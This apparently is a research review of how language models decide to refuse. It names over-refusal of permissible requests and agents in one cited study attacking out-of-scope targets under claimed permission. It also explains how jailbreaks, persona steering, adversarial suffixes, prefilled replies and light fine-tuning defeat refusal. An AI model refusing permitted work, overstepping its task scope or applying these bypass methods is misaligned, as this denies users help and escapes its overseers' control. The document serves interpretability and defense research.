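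Removing the refusal direction at a single layer also had different effects in the two models. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it at layer 15 lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.94 to −4.06, so the model probably became more likely to answer than refuse most harmful prompts. In OLMo-3, removing it at layer 16 raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%, with 33 requests newly refused and 17 newly answered. The two studies chose their directions differently, which could explain part of the difference. Deleting the direction throughout OLMo-3's weights eliminated its refusals, so refusal in that model also depends on the direction, but one layer does not control its effect.

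A refusal may also become fixed at different depths in different models. When Reblitz-Richardson patched between request twins in Llama-3.1-8B, adding harmful content at layer 16 still strengthened the refusal signal, but removing harmful content weakened the signal only at earlier layers. In OLMo-3, removing it still weakened the signal at layer 16. By that layer, Llama thus seems able to start refusing but not to drop a refusal when the harmful content is removed. The evidence for OLMo-3 is limited to the internal signal, because that model rarely refused these requests.

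In models that reason in writing before they answer, the decision can still change much later. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused all seven requests tested. When the reasoning started with an argument that a harmful request was legitimate, the model answered six of ten requests it would normally refuse, and five of ten in a repeat.

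## How do context, persona and defaults create exceptions?

Besides the request, a model's response can depend on whether it recognizes a name, which character it is playing, what the user plans to do, and what it has written in its own reasoning. Any of these can create an exception, but they act on different parts of the computation, and not all of them make the model more helpful. For example, a harmful purpose is part of the condition for refusing, and it is also an exception to the model's tendency to answer questions correctly.

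| Usual response | Exception | Where researchers studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it can't answer | The model recognizes the subject of the question | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Refusing a harmful request | The model has a compliant persona | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Choosing the correct answer | The user states a harmful purpose | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | The model's written reasoning argues for the opposite | GPT-OSS-20B |

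### Defaults that recognition switches off

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, so it responded with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. But when they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the dialogue format, it continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards this kind of guess, because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. Fine-tuning must have added something that stops the guess in a dialogue.

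In the attribution graph for the apology, features for sports promote the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, because features that respond to almost any dialogue between a human and an assistant activate them directly. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

Claude declines to answer almost any question by default, but makes an exception when it recognizes the subject. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, so Claude answers "Basketball".

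The researchers could also create or remove this exception. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave uncertain-sounding replies such as "Hypothetical".

Sometimes the exception applies when it shouldn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. These features seem to respond to familiarity,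 which usually accompanies knowing the answer but did not here.

Contrary to expectations, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Do models use these features at normal strength?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested similar features in Gemma 2 2B. When they steered strongly with a published feature for unknown entities, the model declined 79% of questions about such entities, up from 33%. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

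Che and Li then used interchange patching on matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from an unknown-entity question into a known-entity one reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined. Patching a feature that marks known entities reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. As a check on the method, they set a refusal direction to its average value on refused prompts, and refusals rose by 29 points, so their tests can detect an effect at natural strength.

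Familiarity may still matter, since a single feature may capture only a small part of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Che and Li took the average difference between activations on known and unknown entities as a direction. Copying values along this direction from unknown-entity questions into known-entity questions reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but copying in reverse removed only 7% of that difference. The signal is nearly enough to make Llama decline, but Llama can also decline without it, perhaps because other components carry the same information. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%.

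Che and Li's results don't refute that account of Claude, because the researchers there manipulated groups of features rather than single ones. But those interventions were also strong, so the results are a reason to be cautious about the account.

Detecting an unknown entity may even make a model less likely to decline. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones but lowered the scores of refusal words. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was about to begin its reply by copying the start of the country's name.

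### Not every model declines by default

In Qwen3-1.7B, answering is the default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that all 147 of the model's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused obscure questions about earlier events, and got about two-thirds of them wrong. A search through 32,768 features found none that marked made-up answers, as we would expect if the model makes up an answer through its ordinary answering process but without the relevant fact.

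Llama-3.2-3B behaves more like Claude. When asked about events after its training data ended, it declined in 97.5% of the cases where it did not answer correctly. The difference probably comes from post-training. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

When the study steered Qwen3-1.7B strongly away from declining, the model gave wrong answers to 77% of 30 questions it had previously declined. For the questions it got wrong, the refusal had not blocked knowledge that the model could otherwise have used.

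Refusing a question because the model doesn't know the answer also shares part of its mechanism with refusing a dangerous request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* computed a direction for each kind of refusal by comparing refused prompts with matched ones that the model answers. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in the early to middle layers, and differences emerged mainly near the end of the network. The study suggests that a model commits to refusing before it determines the reason. This could help explain why the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable, although the evidence for this order comes mostly from reading activations rather than changing them.

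### Personas that change the response

A persona is a character that a model adopts, often because of an instruction placed before the conversation. In an example Anthropic described in August 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as a preschool student, said it didn't know the square root of 27 and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the correct answer, 3√3, when it had no persona or was acting as a graduate student.

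The attribution graph linked "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the "I don't know" response. A feature for hard problems also contributed. This feature was active for the graduate student too, so it was not enough on its own to make Claude decline. It was inactive when the preschooler was asked about the square root of 25 and answered. The persona and the difficulty of the question therefore seem to act together, though this account rests mainly on one graph.

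A persona can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to be either fully forthcoming or evasive, and used the difference in mean activations as a direction for a compliant persona. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Qwen's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

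When steering stopped Llama from refusing, the model usually did not give a harmful answer instead. Automated judges counted 42.2% of its replies as harmful and 56.2% as neither refusals nor harmful answers, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. The steered model's replies to 50 harmless prompts were all coherent, so steering had not made it incoherent in general.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal in Llama at different layers, with the persona still added at layer 20:

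| Further intervention | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Add the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Adding the refusal signal at layer 14 had almost no effect, but adding it after layer 20 restored many refusals. If the persona had kept the signal from forming, adding it at layer 14 should have made up for the loss. The results therefore suggest that Llama computed the refusal and the persona then suppressed it. The late additions caused no refusals on the harmless prompts, so they probably strengthened a signal that the harmful requests had already produced.

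However, the experiment's design partly guarantees this result. Zhong and Li added the persona at layer 20, so it could not have affected earlier layers. A persona from a written instruction is present from the start and could interfere earlier. The refusal rate returned to 96.8% when they removed the persona direction at layer 20, but this mostly shows that removing a vector undoes the effect of adding it.

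It is also unclear why adding the refusal direction at layer 14 failed. One safety classifier flagged 98.1% of the resulting replies as unsafe, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them. Adding the direction that early may have disrupted the model, in which case the failure is weak evidence about suppression. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 provides better evidence. This restored refusals two layers after the persona had entered, so the model still had the information it needed to refuse.

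Earlier work also suggests that refusal takes effect in later layers. *Who's asking?* (2024), a study of how a model's picture of the user affects refusal, decoded text directly from early layers and usually recovered harmful information even when the model refused.

Personas work through more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the compliant persona's direction points slightly away from the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a direction for role-play in the same model points partly toward refusal, with a cosine of +0.65.

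### A harmful purpose that blocks the correct answer

When a stated harmful purpose lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on two-option questions from 100% to 48.1%, Anthropic traced the failure to attention.

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query at the current position with a key at each earlier token. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, some heads match a query for the needed answer with a key for the correct answer, and so copy the correct option forward. When the user stated a harmful purpose, these heads no longer attended reliably to the correct option, so the interference happens in attention itself rather than in a later layer that reverses the choice.

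The interference comes from the "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which represents offering a safer alternative. On the query side, this feature lowers the attention score when paired with a key for detected harm. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The feature hardly interacted with the key for the correct answer, so the mechanism doesn't target correct answers as such.

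A simplified score for each option is

$$\text{score} = C - R \times H$$

where C is the support for that option as the correct answer, R is the strength of the refuse-and-redirect feature and H is the harm the model detects at that option. Suppose C is 3 for the correct option and 1 for the incorrect one. Suppose also that four harm features each add 1 to H at the correct option, and that H is 0.5 at the incorrect one. With these invented numbers:

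| Change | Correct option | Incorrect option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with R = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Incorrect |
| Set R to 0 | 3 | 1 | Correct |
| Remove one harm feature from the correct option | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.5 | Incorrect |
| Add 2 units of harm to the incorrect option | −1 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | Correct |

The experiments on Claude showed the same pattern. Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93% even when the researchers changed only the queries of some middle-layer heads. Suppressing harm detection on the correct answer did not reliably raise accuracy, but strengthening it on the incorrect answer raised accuracy to 81%.

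The toy version assumes that several features carry the harm signal, which is one of Anthropic's suggested explanations for the asymmetry. The asymmetry may also come from parts of the activations that the feature dictionary did not capture, since these interacted with the refuse-and-redirect feature too. Nobody has worked out what those parts do.

An accuracy near 50% also suggests that the heads stopped tracking the correct answer. If Claude had been systematically choosing wrong answers to mislead the user, accuracy would have fallen toward zero. Claude had the knowledge and could use it again once the interference stopped, unlike Qwen3-1.7B, which mostly gave wrong answers when steered away from declining.

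The base model still scored 100% when the user stated a harmful purpose, so the behavior depends on later training. That training may have built the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. Anthropic found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Claude offered a template for a legitimate one. Anthropic presents all of this as preliminary work.

### Reasoning that reopens the decision

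Reblitz-Richardson describes Llama-3.1-8B as committing to a refusal early, because at layer 16 removing harmful content has little effect on its refusal signal. Across 36 request pairs, patching harmful content in at that layer raised the signal by 0.142 on average, while patching it out changed the signal by −0.014. The imbalance was not clear at layer 12. Qwen2.5-7B is more like OLMo-3, since its signal still moved in both directions at the layer tested.

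In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision can change even later, since arguments inserted into the model's written reasoning can reverse a decision to refuse or to comply. The refusal signal also moved toward compliance as the arguments for answering became stronger, but signals along about one in five random directions moved as far. These results show that the arguments can change the model's behavior, but not that they do so through the refusal direction.

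Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models commit earlier when their refusals depend on a broader range of moral content, as Llama's seem to. This is only a hypothesis, because it is based on three models that differ in many other ways.

Results from a second reasoning model give clearer evidence that written reasoning can sustain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusing. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was left in place, 70% when there was no reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning preserved 48% of this effect after the steering ended, so the text a model writes can maintain part of its decision even when its activations are no longer being altered.

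*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looked for where in the reasoning the decision forms. The study cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times. If most completions comply when the cut comes just before a sentence and refuse when it comes just after, that sentence probably influenced the decision. The study used prompts where the outcome varied between reasoning traces but hardly varied once a trace was complete, so it covers cases where reasoning matters most rather than typical requests.

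A model can also reason its way to an exception that nothing in the request supports. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behavior in reasoning traces, includes a category for traces in which the model settles on a charitable interpretation of the user's intent and uses it to justify complying. In some of these traces, the model invents a harmless user in place of the real one.

### Professional roles and permissions

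Some exceptions to a model's usual refusals are legitimate. A doctor may need information that the model would withhold from other users, and a company that builds a product on the model may permit things that are off by default. Most of the evidence on such cases concerns what models do, and little interpretability research has examined the computations behind it.

Context sometimes works as intended. In an exploratory test of 24 ambiguous requests, such as how to get into a locked phone, Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 33% of requests with a benign explanation, 62% with no explanation and 71% with a harmful one.

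But claims of authority can also increase refusals. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), four small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompts included unverifiable claims of legal authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The study doesn't establish the mechanism, but the legal context may make a harmless request more like those that safety training taught the model to refuse.

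A user's stated role can even affect whether a model answers unrelated questions. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), users who introduced themselves as skilled safecrackers were likely to get refusals on neutral factual questions. In such cases, the model seems to treat information about the user as evidence about the request.

Models may also refuse even when they recognize a good reason for an exception. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, although they engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases. However, a model may write about a reason without using it in its decision.

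Two papers study the internals of models but don't settle how models handle permission. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal mechanism of refusal depends on context when a request asks the model to act through a tool. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a gate that compares a model's activations with patterns for authorized requests, then allows, steers or blocks the reply. Because researchers added the gate, it doesn't show how an unmodified model treats permission.

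We therefore don't know whether a real model detects less harm when a shop owner asks about shoplifting, or detects the same harm and makes an exception. Researchers could measure the signal along the harmfulness direction with and without the stated role. If that signal stayed the same while the refusal signal fell, they could patch activations between the two requests to look for the ones that produce the exception.

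Models that act on their own can also wrongly infer that they have permission. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined cases in which AI models attacked targets outside the scope of their task. The models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in between 40% (Anthropic's Mythos 5) and 99% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) of these cases. Two of their most common justifications were that some of the consequences were acceptable and that they had permission. The written reasoning can't show whether a belief in permission caused the attacks or only justified them, but it does show that the models often went ahead after considering the harm.

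## Which step fails when a jailbreak works?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm early enough, carry that information to the point where the reply begins, and then refuse instead of answering. A jailbreak can work by disrupting any of these steps. The model complies in each case, so its reply rarely shows which step failed.

### Harm becomes readable too late

A model that can decode a disguised request still needs many layers to do it. Frank gave encoded requests to Phi-4-mini, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and all three treated them as puzzles to solve instead of refusing. In Phi-4-mini, the encoding cut the harm signal at layer 16 by 88%. The trigger head in layer 13, which normally helps start a refusal, contributed 78% less to the refusal score (0.16, down from 0.74).

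At layer 13, the encoded harmful requests looked the same as harmless ones. Their harm score rose above the harmless level only in layers 24 to 29. A head in layer 13 can't use information that first appears in layer 24, even information about earlier words, because each layer receives input only from the layers before it.

Frank calls this a failure to bind recognition to refusal, not a failure of recognition. But recognition was probably weak as well as late. The late rise was only 3 to 4 points, while plain harmful requests scored 37 at layer 16, though scores from different layers aren't strictly comparable.

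Frank also copied the trigger head's activation from the plain version of a request into the encoded one. This restored refusal in six of eight cases in Phi-4-mini and in none in Qwen3-8B. The Phi-4-mini result is surprising, because disabling the same head on plain requests had left 32 of 33 refusals in place. The encoding must therefore weaken other routes to refusal too, and restoring one route is often enough to make the model refuse again. Most of this evidence comes from a single type of encoding.

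### The harm signal doesn't reach the reply

In other jailbreaks, the harmful request is in plain view. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker finds by computer search and adds to a request to prevent refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. The suffix reduced alignment with the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt to about the level of harmless instructions. Random suffixes of the same length left the alignment high, so extra text alone didn't cause the drop.

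They then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed less to refusal. The harmful words were still in the prompt, but the heads carried less information from them to the end of the prompt. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports a similar drop in Llama 2, where several kinds of jailbreak reduced the combined influence of the eight most important safety heads.

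Zhao and colleagues concluded that models identify jailbroken prompts as harmful but don't refuse them. This conclusion is somewhat too general, because the harm signal stayed high for only some jailbreaks.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the signal from the request to the reply. They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones and presented both with and without roleplay text. Let r be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without the roleplay, and δ the same difference with it. They measured how much of the original difference remained by

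$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the signal along r is as strong as before, and 0 means none of it remains. When roleplay prevented a refusal, the score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the reply. When the model refused despite the roleplay, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

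The high score at the request is partly guaranteed, because roleplay instructions that come after the request can't affect the signal there. The comparison just before the reply is more informative. It also suggests that a plain request produces a much stronger signal than is necessary for refusal, since some requests were still refused when the signal was less than a third as strong.

Adding back the missing difference just before the reply restored refusal in up to 100% of cases in selected settings. That figure is optimistic because Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested these corrections on the same requests. They got better evidence from a test on separate requests in Llama-3.1-8B, where they replaced the outputs of three heads in layer 15 with the outputs those heads produced when the prompt had no fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points. This shows that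 the heads affect compliance, but not that they do so by weakening the measured harm signal.

### The answer has already begun

Some attacks supply the first words of the model's reply. Kwon found that this reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The supplied words can't have weakened the harm signal in the prompt, because the model computes that signal before it reaches them.

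Kwon tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction at different points in the reply. Adding it to the first half produced refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it to the whole reply (41%). Adding it to the second half produced refusals in only 6%, even at double strength, so the outcome depends mostly on an early part of the reply. Copying in activations from the model's own refusals restored refusal in 74% of cases, while a random control restored it in none.

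To test whether the supplied words specifically disable safety training, Kwon blocked attention from the early reply to those words in a base model, which had no safety training. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked a similar amount of attention elsewhere. This suggests the attack works mainly through a language model's ordinary tendency to continue text. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) similarly describes a competition between heads that promote continuation and heads that promote safety. Its steering method strengthens the safety heads and counteracts the continuation heads.

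A partial jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku combines late detection with this tendency to continue. Lindsey and colleagues used a prompt that concealed the word "bomb", so that Claude had to assemble it. Claude wrote the word, began a harmful answer, and refused after one sentence. The attribution graphs suggest the following steps:

1. Before Claude wrote the word, separate features promoted its parts, and nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb. Claude had about a 10% chance of misspelling it. There was not yet a represented danger to trigger a refusal.
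2. Once the word was on the page, features for bombs became active, but Claude did not connect them with the request for instructions. The two most relevant features for harm or refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak level on a plain request.
3. Claude then restated the request in its own words, and features for making a bomb reached about 80% of their usual strength. By then it had begun to answer, and it had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at that point.
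4. Further into the sentence, grammar and consistency with the earlier words made a refusal unlikely until the sentence or clause ended. At the start of the next sentence, Claude refused.

The researchers tested the second step by activating a feature for making a bomb as soon as Claude had written the word "bomb". Activating it at ten times the strength it reached later could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. So to refuse, Claude seems to have needed the combination of the topic and the request, which it normally forms when it reads the plain question.

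The role of the sentence boundary is less clear. When the researchers suppressed features for new sentences but held attention fixed, Claude usually still refused, but without starting with "However". When they also let attention change, Claude kept answering. The boundary therefore seems to affect refusal through attention, which attribution graphs don't explain. They also don't show why the refusal features stayed mostly inactive after the word appeared.

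### Does the harm signal fall, or only the refusal signal?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) proposed that jailbreaks make a model represent a request as less harmful. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts in four chat models. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction align less with a harmfulness direction. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B.

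However, the size of the drop did not predict success. Hiding a request among creative writing tasks caused one of the largest drops, yet succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, assigning the model an evil persona caused a smaller drop but succeeded 97% of the time.

Another problem is that Ball and colleagues measured harm at the template token that marks the end of the instruction, where activations are closely related to refusal. They may therefore have mistaken a fall in the refusal signal for a fall in the harm signal. When they averaged over all the instruction's tokens instead, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This supports the objection, though the drops did not disappear.

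Chua and colleagues measured harm at the last instruction token and refusal after it, and found that the answer depends on the attack. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, successful jailbreaks of three types gave different results:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low |
| Rewritten request | Low | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |

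The persona result agrees with Zhao and colleagues, and the other two results support the idea that some jailbreaks lower the harm signal. Llama complied with the rewritten requests even though the refusal signal was high, so a high value along the refusal direction at one layer is not always enough to produce a refusal.

The harm signal recovered once Llama began to write harmful answers. In replies to persona prompts and rewritten requests, it was about as strong as in other harmful answers, but it recovered less in replies to disguised code. The researchers computed their directions from plain requests, and the model might represent harm in code along a different direction, so a low score on disguised code doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the harm.

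### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Ball and colleagues found that a vector computed from one type of jailbreak can also block other types. They computed each type's vector by averaging the changes that the jailbreak made to the model's activations. They subtracted the vector from the activations while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including other types. Most vectors reduced the average success rate from 100% to less than 5%, while random vectors left it between 57% and 71%. The researchers concluded that the jailbreaks share a component.

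Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that different jailbreaks work through distinct mechanisms. In a study of 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods, they trained probes on the last prompt token of five models to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on types of attack they had seen in training, and over 80% accurate in three of the models. On an attack type left out of training, average accuracy was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing.

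Neither result settles the question. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply restore some of the refusal signal, which could stop many attacks regardless of which step they disrupted. A probe can also fail on a new attack because it learned the style of the old ones, even if the old and new attacks share a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues also counted incoherent answers as failed jailbreaks, so their probes had to predict incoherent answers as well as refusals.

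The most likely reason corrections transfer better than predictors is that jailbreaks begin differently but many end up weakening the same late signal. For example, a persona and a meaningless suffix can both reduce refusal without having much else in common.

### Strengthening the link between harm and refusal

If jailbreaks exploit a weak link between harm and refusal, training that strengthens the link should stop many of them. Chua and colleagues tested this with their HARC method, whose name stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities of the model's activations with the harm and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

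$$L = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where m is a target level. The penalty disappears when both signals reach it. For harmless prompts, a similar penalty discourages positive values of either signal. HARC applies these penalties to both the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its usual answers to harmless ones.

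The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts:

| Model | Training | Success of rewritten requests | Success of code disguises | Average success of four attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 47.0% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| | HARC | 6.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
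| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 74.8% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 50.5% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| | HARC | 14.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC made both models more resistant to jailbreaks without making them refuse more of these harmless requests. We would expect this if the link was a weak point. The much smaller improvement on disguised code also fits, because strengthening the link does little when there is hardly any harm signal to pass along.

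The results don't show that the link changed, though. The two terms in the penalty are separate, so training could satisfy them by strengthening detection and refusal independently. The harm and refusal directions did become more similar in the layers that HARC targeted, which suggests some coupling but could also result from pushing both signals up and down on the same prompts. A better test would raise only the harm signal after training and check whether refusal increases more than it did before training.

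Someone with access to the model's weights can also easily remove the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat HARC.

### Over-refusal as the opposite failure

Over-refusal can also come from different steps. A model may mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, or it may detect little harm and refuse anyway, as the models Zhao and colleagues tested seemed to do.

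Kwon separated the effects of harm and alarming language by testing harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words. Refusal depended mainly on harm, but alarming words also caused some refusals of harmless requests. The harm signal changed little with the wording. Wording therefore seems to affect refusal partly independently of the harm signal, at least in the small models Kwon tested. Claude's refusal to explain how to detect a bomb when "bomb" was spelled oddly may be a similar case.

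These two failures need different remedies. Better harm detection would help a model that mistakes a bath bomb for a weapon, but not one that already represents the request as harmless and refuses anyway. HARC may reduce over-refusal because it also penalizes the refusal signal on harmless prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts had no such penalty, and over-refusal more than doubled in both models.

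Steering against a jailbreak can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations toward their average without the roleplay scenario. This reduced harmful compliance, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Restoring refusal is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has repaired refusal's link to harm, unless the model still answers harmless requests.

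### What ordinary requests hide about the gate

The toy model, which refuses when h − e exceeds 5, leaves out several things that these failures reveal. Let t be the share of the harm signal that reaches the gate in time, w the effect of alarming wording, and c the pull of an answer already under way. The model now refuses if

$$t h + w - e - c > 5$$

With no exception (e = 0) and invented numbers:

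| Case | h | t | w | c | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Refuses |
| Harm signal arrives late or gets lost on the way | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Answers |
| Harmful answer already begun | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Answers |
| Harmless request with alarming wording | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | Refuses |
| Ordinary harmless request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Answers |

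The first and last rows are the ordinary cases, where t is 1 and w and c are 0. A tester who used only such requests would have no reason to include these terms. Encoded requests show that harm has to be readable by a certain layer. Suffixes and roleplay show that the signal also has to reach the reply. Answers that have already begun show that refusal competes with continuation, and over-refusal shows that the gate can respond to something other than harm.

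Adding 5 to the total makes the toy model refuse in both jailbreak cases, even though a different step failed in each. To find the failed step, researchers have to measure the harm signal at several layers and positions, then restore it where it disappears.

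## Do other conditional behaviors have the same structure?

Models also respond conditionally in ways that have nothing to do with harm. A model may slant its answers to politically sensitive questions, follow an if-then rule written into the prompt, or behave differently when the prompt contains a phrase that someone planted in its training data. If the condition, gate and response can be separated in these cases too, methods developed for refusal are more likely to work on other conditional behaviors.

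### Political questions

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied political censorship in nine openly available models, eight of them from Chinese labs. Frank trained a probe to distinguish 24 questions on topics sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, from 24 matched questions on other subjects.

The probe separated the two sets perfectly in every model, but with about 4,000 numbers per prompt, a classifier can separate any 48 prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the probe did just as well after Frank shuffled the labels. A better test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and try it on a sixth. Its accuracy on the sixth was 94% to 100% at the best layer of each model, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels. The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity in general, although each held-out topic supplied at most eight prompts.

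The models' responses differed much more than their detection. Human raters coded 32 Chinese-language replies from each of four models, and a reply could fall into more than one category:

| Model | Probe accuracy on a new topic | Slanted | Evasive | Accurate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 3% | 88% | 12% |
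| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 59% | 34% | 0% |

A test that counted only refusals would rate GLM-4-9B as the most restrictive of these models, although that model gave by far the most accurate answers. The probes and the replies came from different sets of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that each model detected the sensitivity of the questions it slanted or evaded.

The language of the question can also change the response. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by pointing the user to official channels, but only 2% in English. The models were sensitive to the same political targets in both languages.

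Frank also looked for a model that detects sensitive topics but doesn't change its responses to them, and proposed Yi-1.5-9B, which refused none of the English prompts and 6.2% of the Chinese ones. These low refusal rates are weak evidence for a missing gate, because Qwen2.5-7B also rarely refuses but slants its answers instead. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with its data.

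### What happens without the sensitivity signal?

To test whether the models use the sensitivity signal, Frank subtracted its direction from their activations. This eliminated political refusals, while subtracting directions for sentiment or formality had little effect. But accurate replies from GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini together rose only from 15 of 32 to 17 of 32, although Frank describes these models as answering correctly once the direction is gone.

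When Frank subtracted the political direction in Qwen3-8B, 39% of the replies described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the direction's component, so the strength of the intervention may have caused some of these errors. But subtracting the safety-refusal direction caused no errors of this kind, so the political direction in Qwen3-8B probably carries information about the topic as well as its sensitivity.

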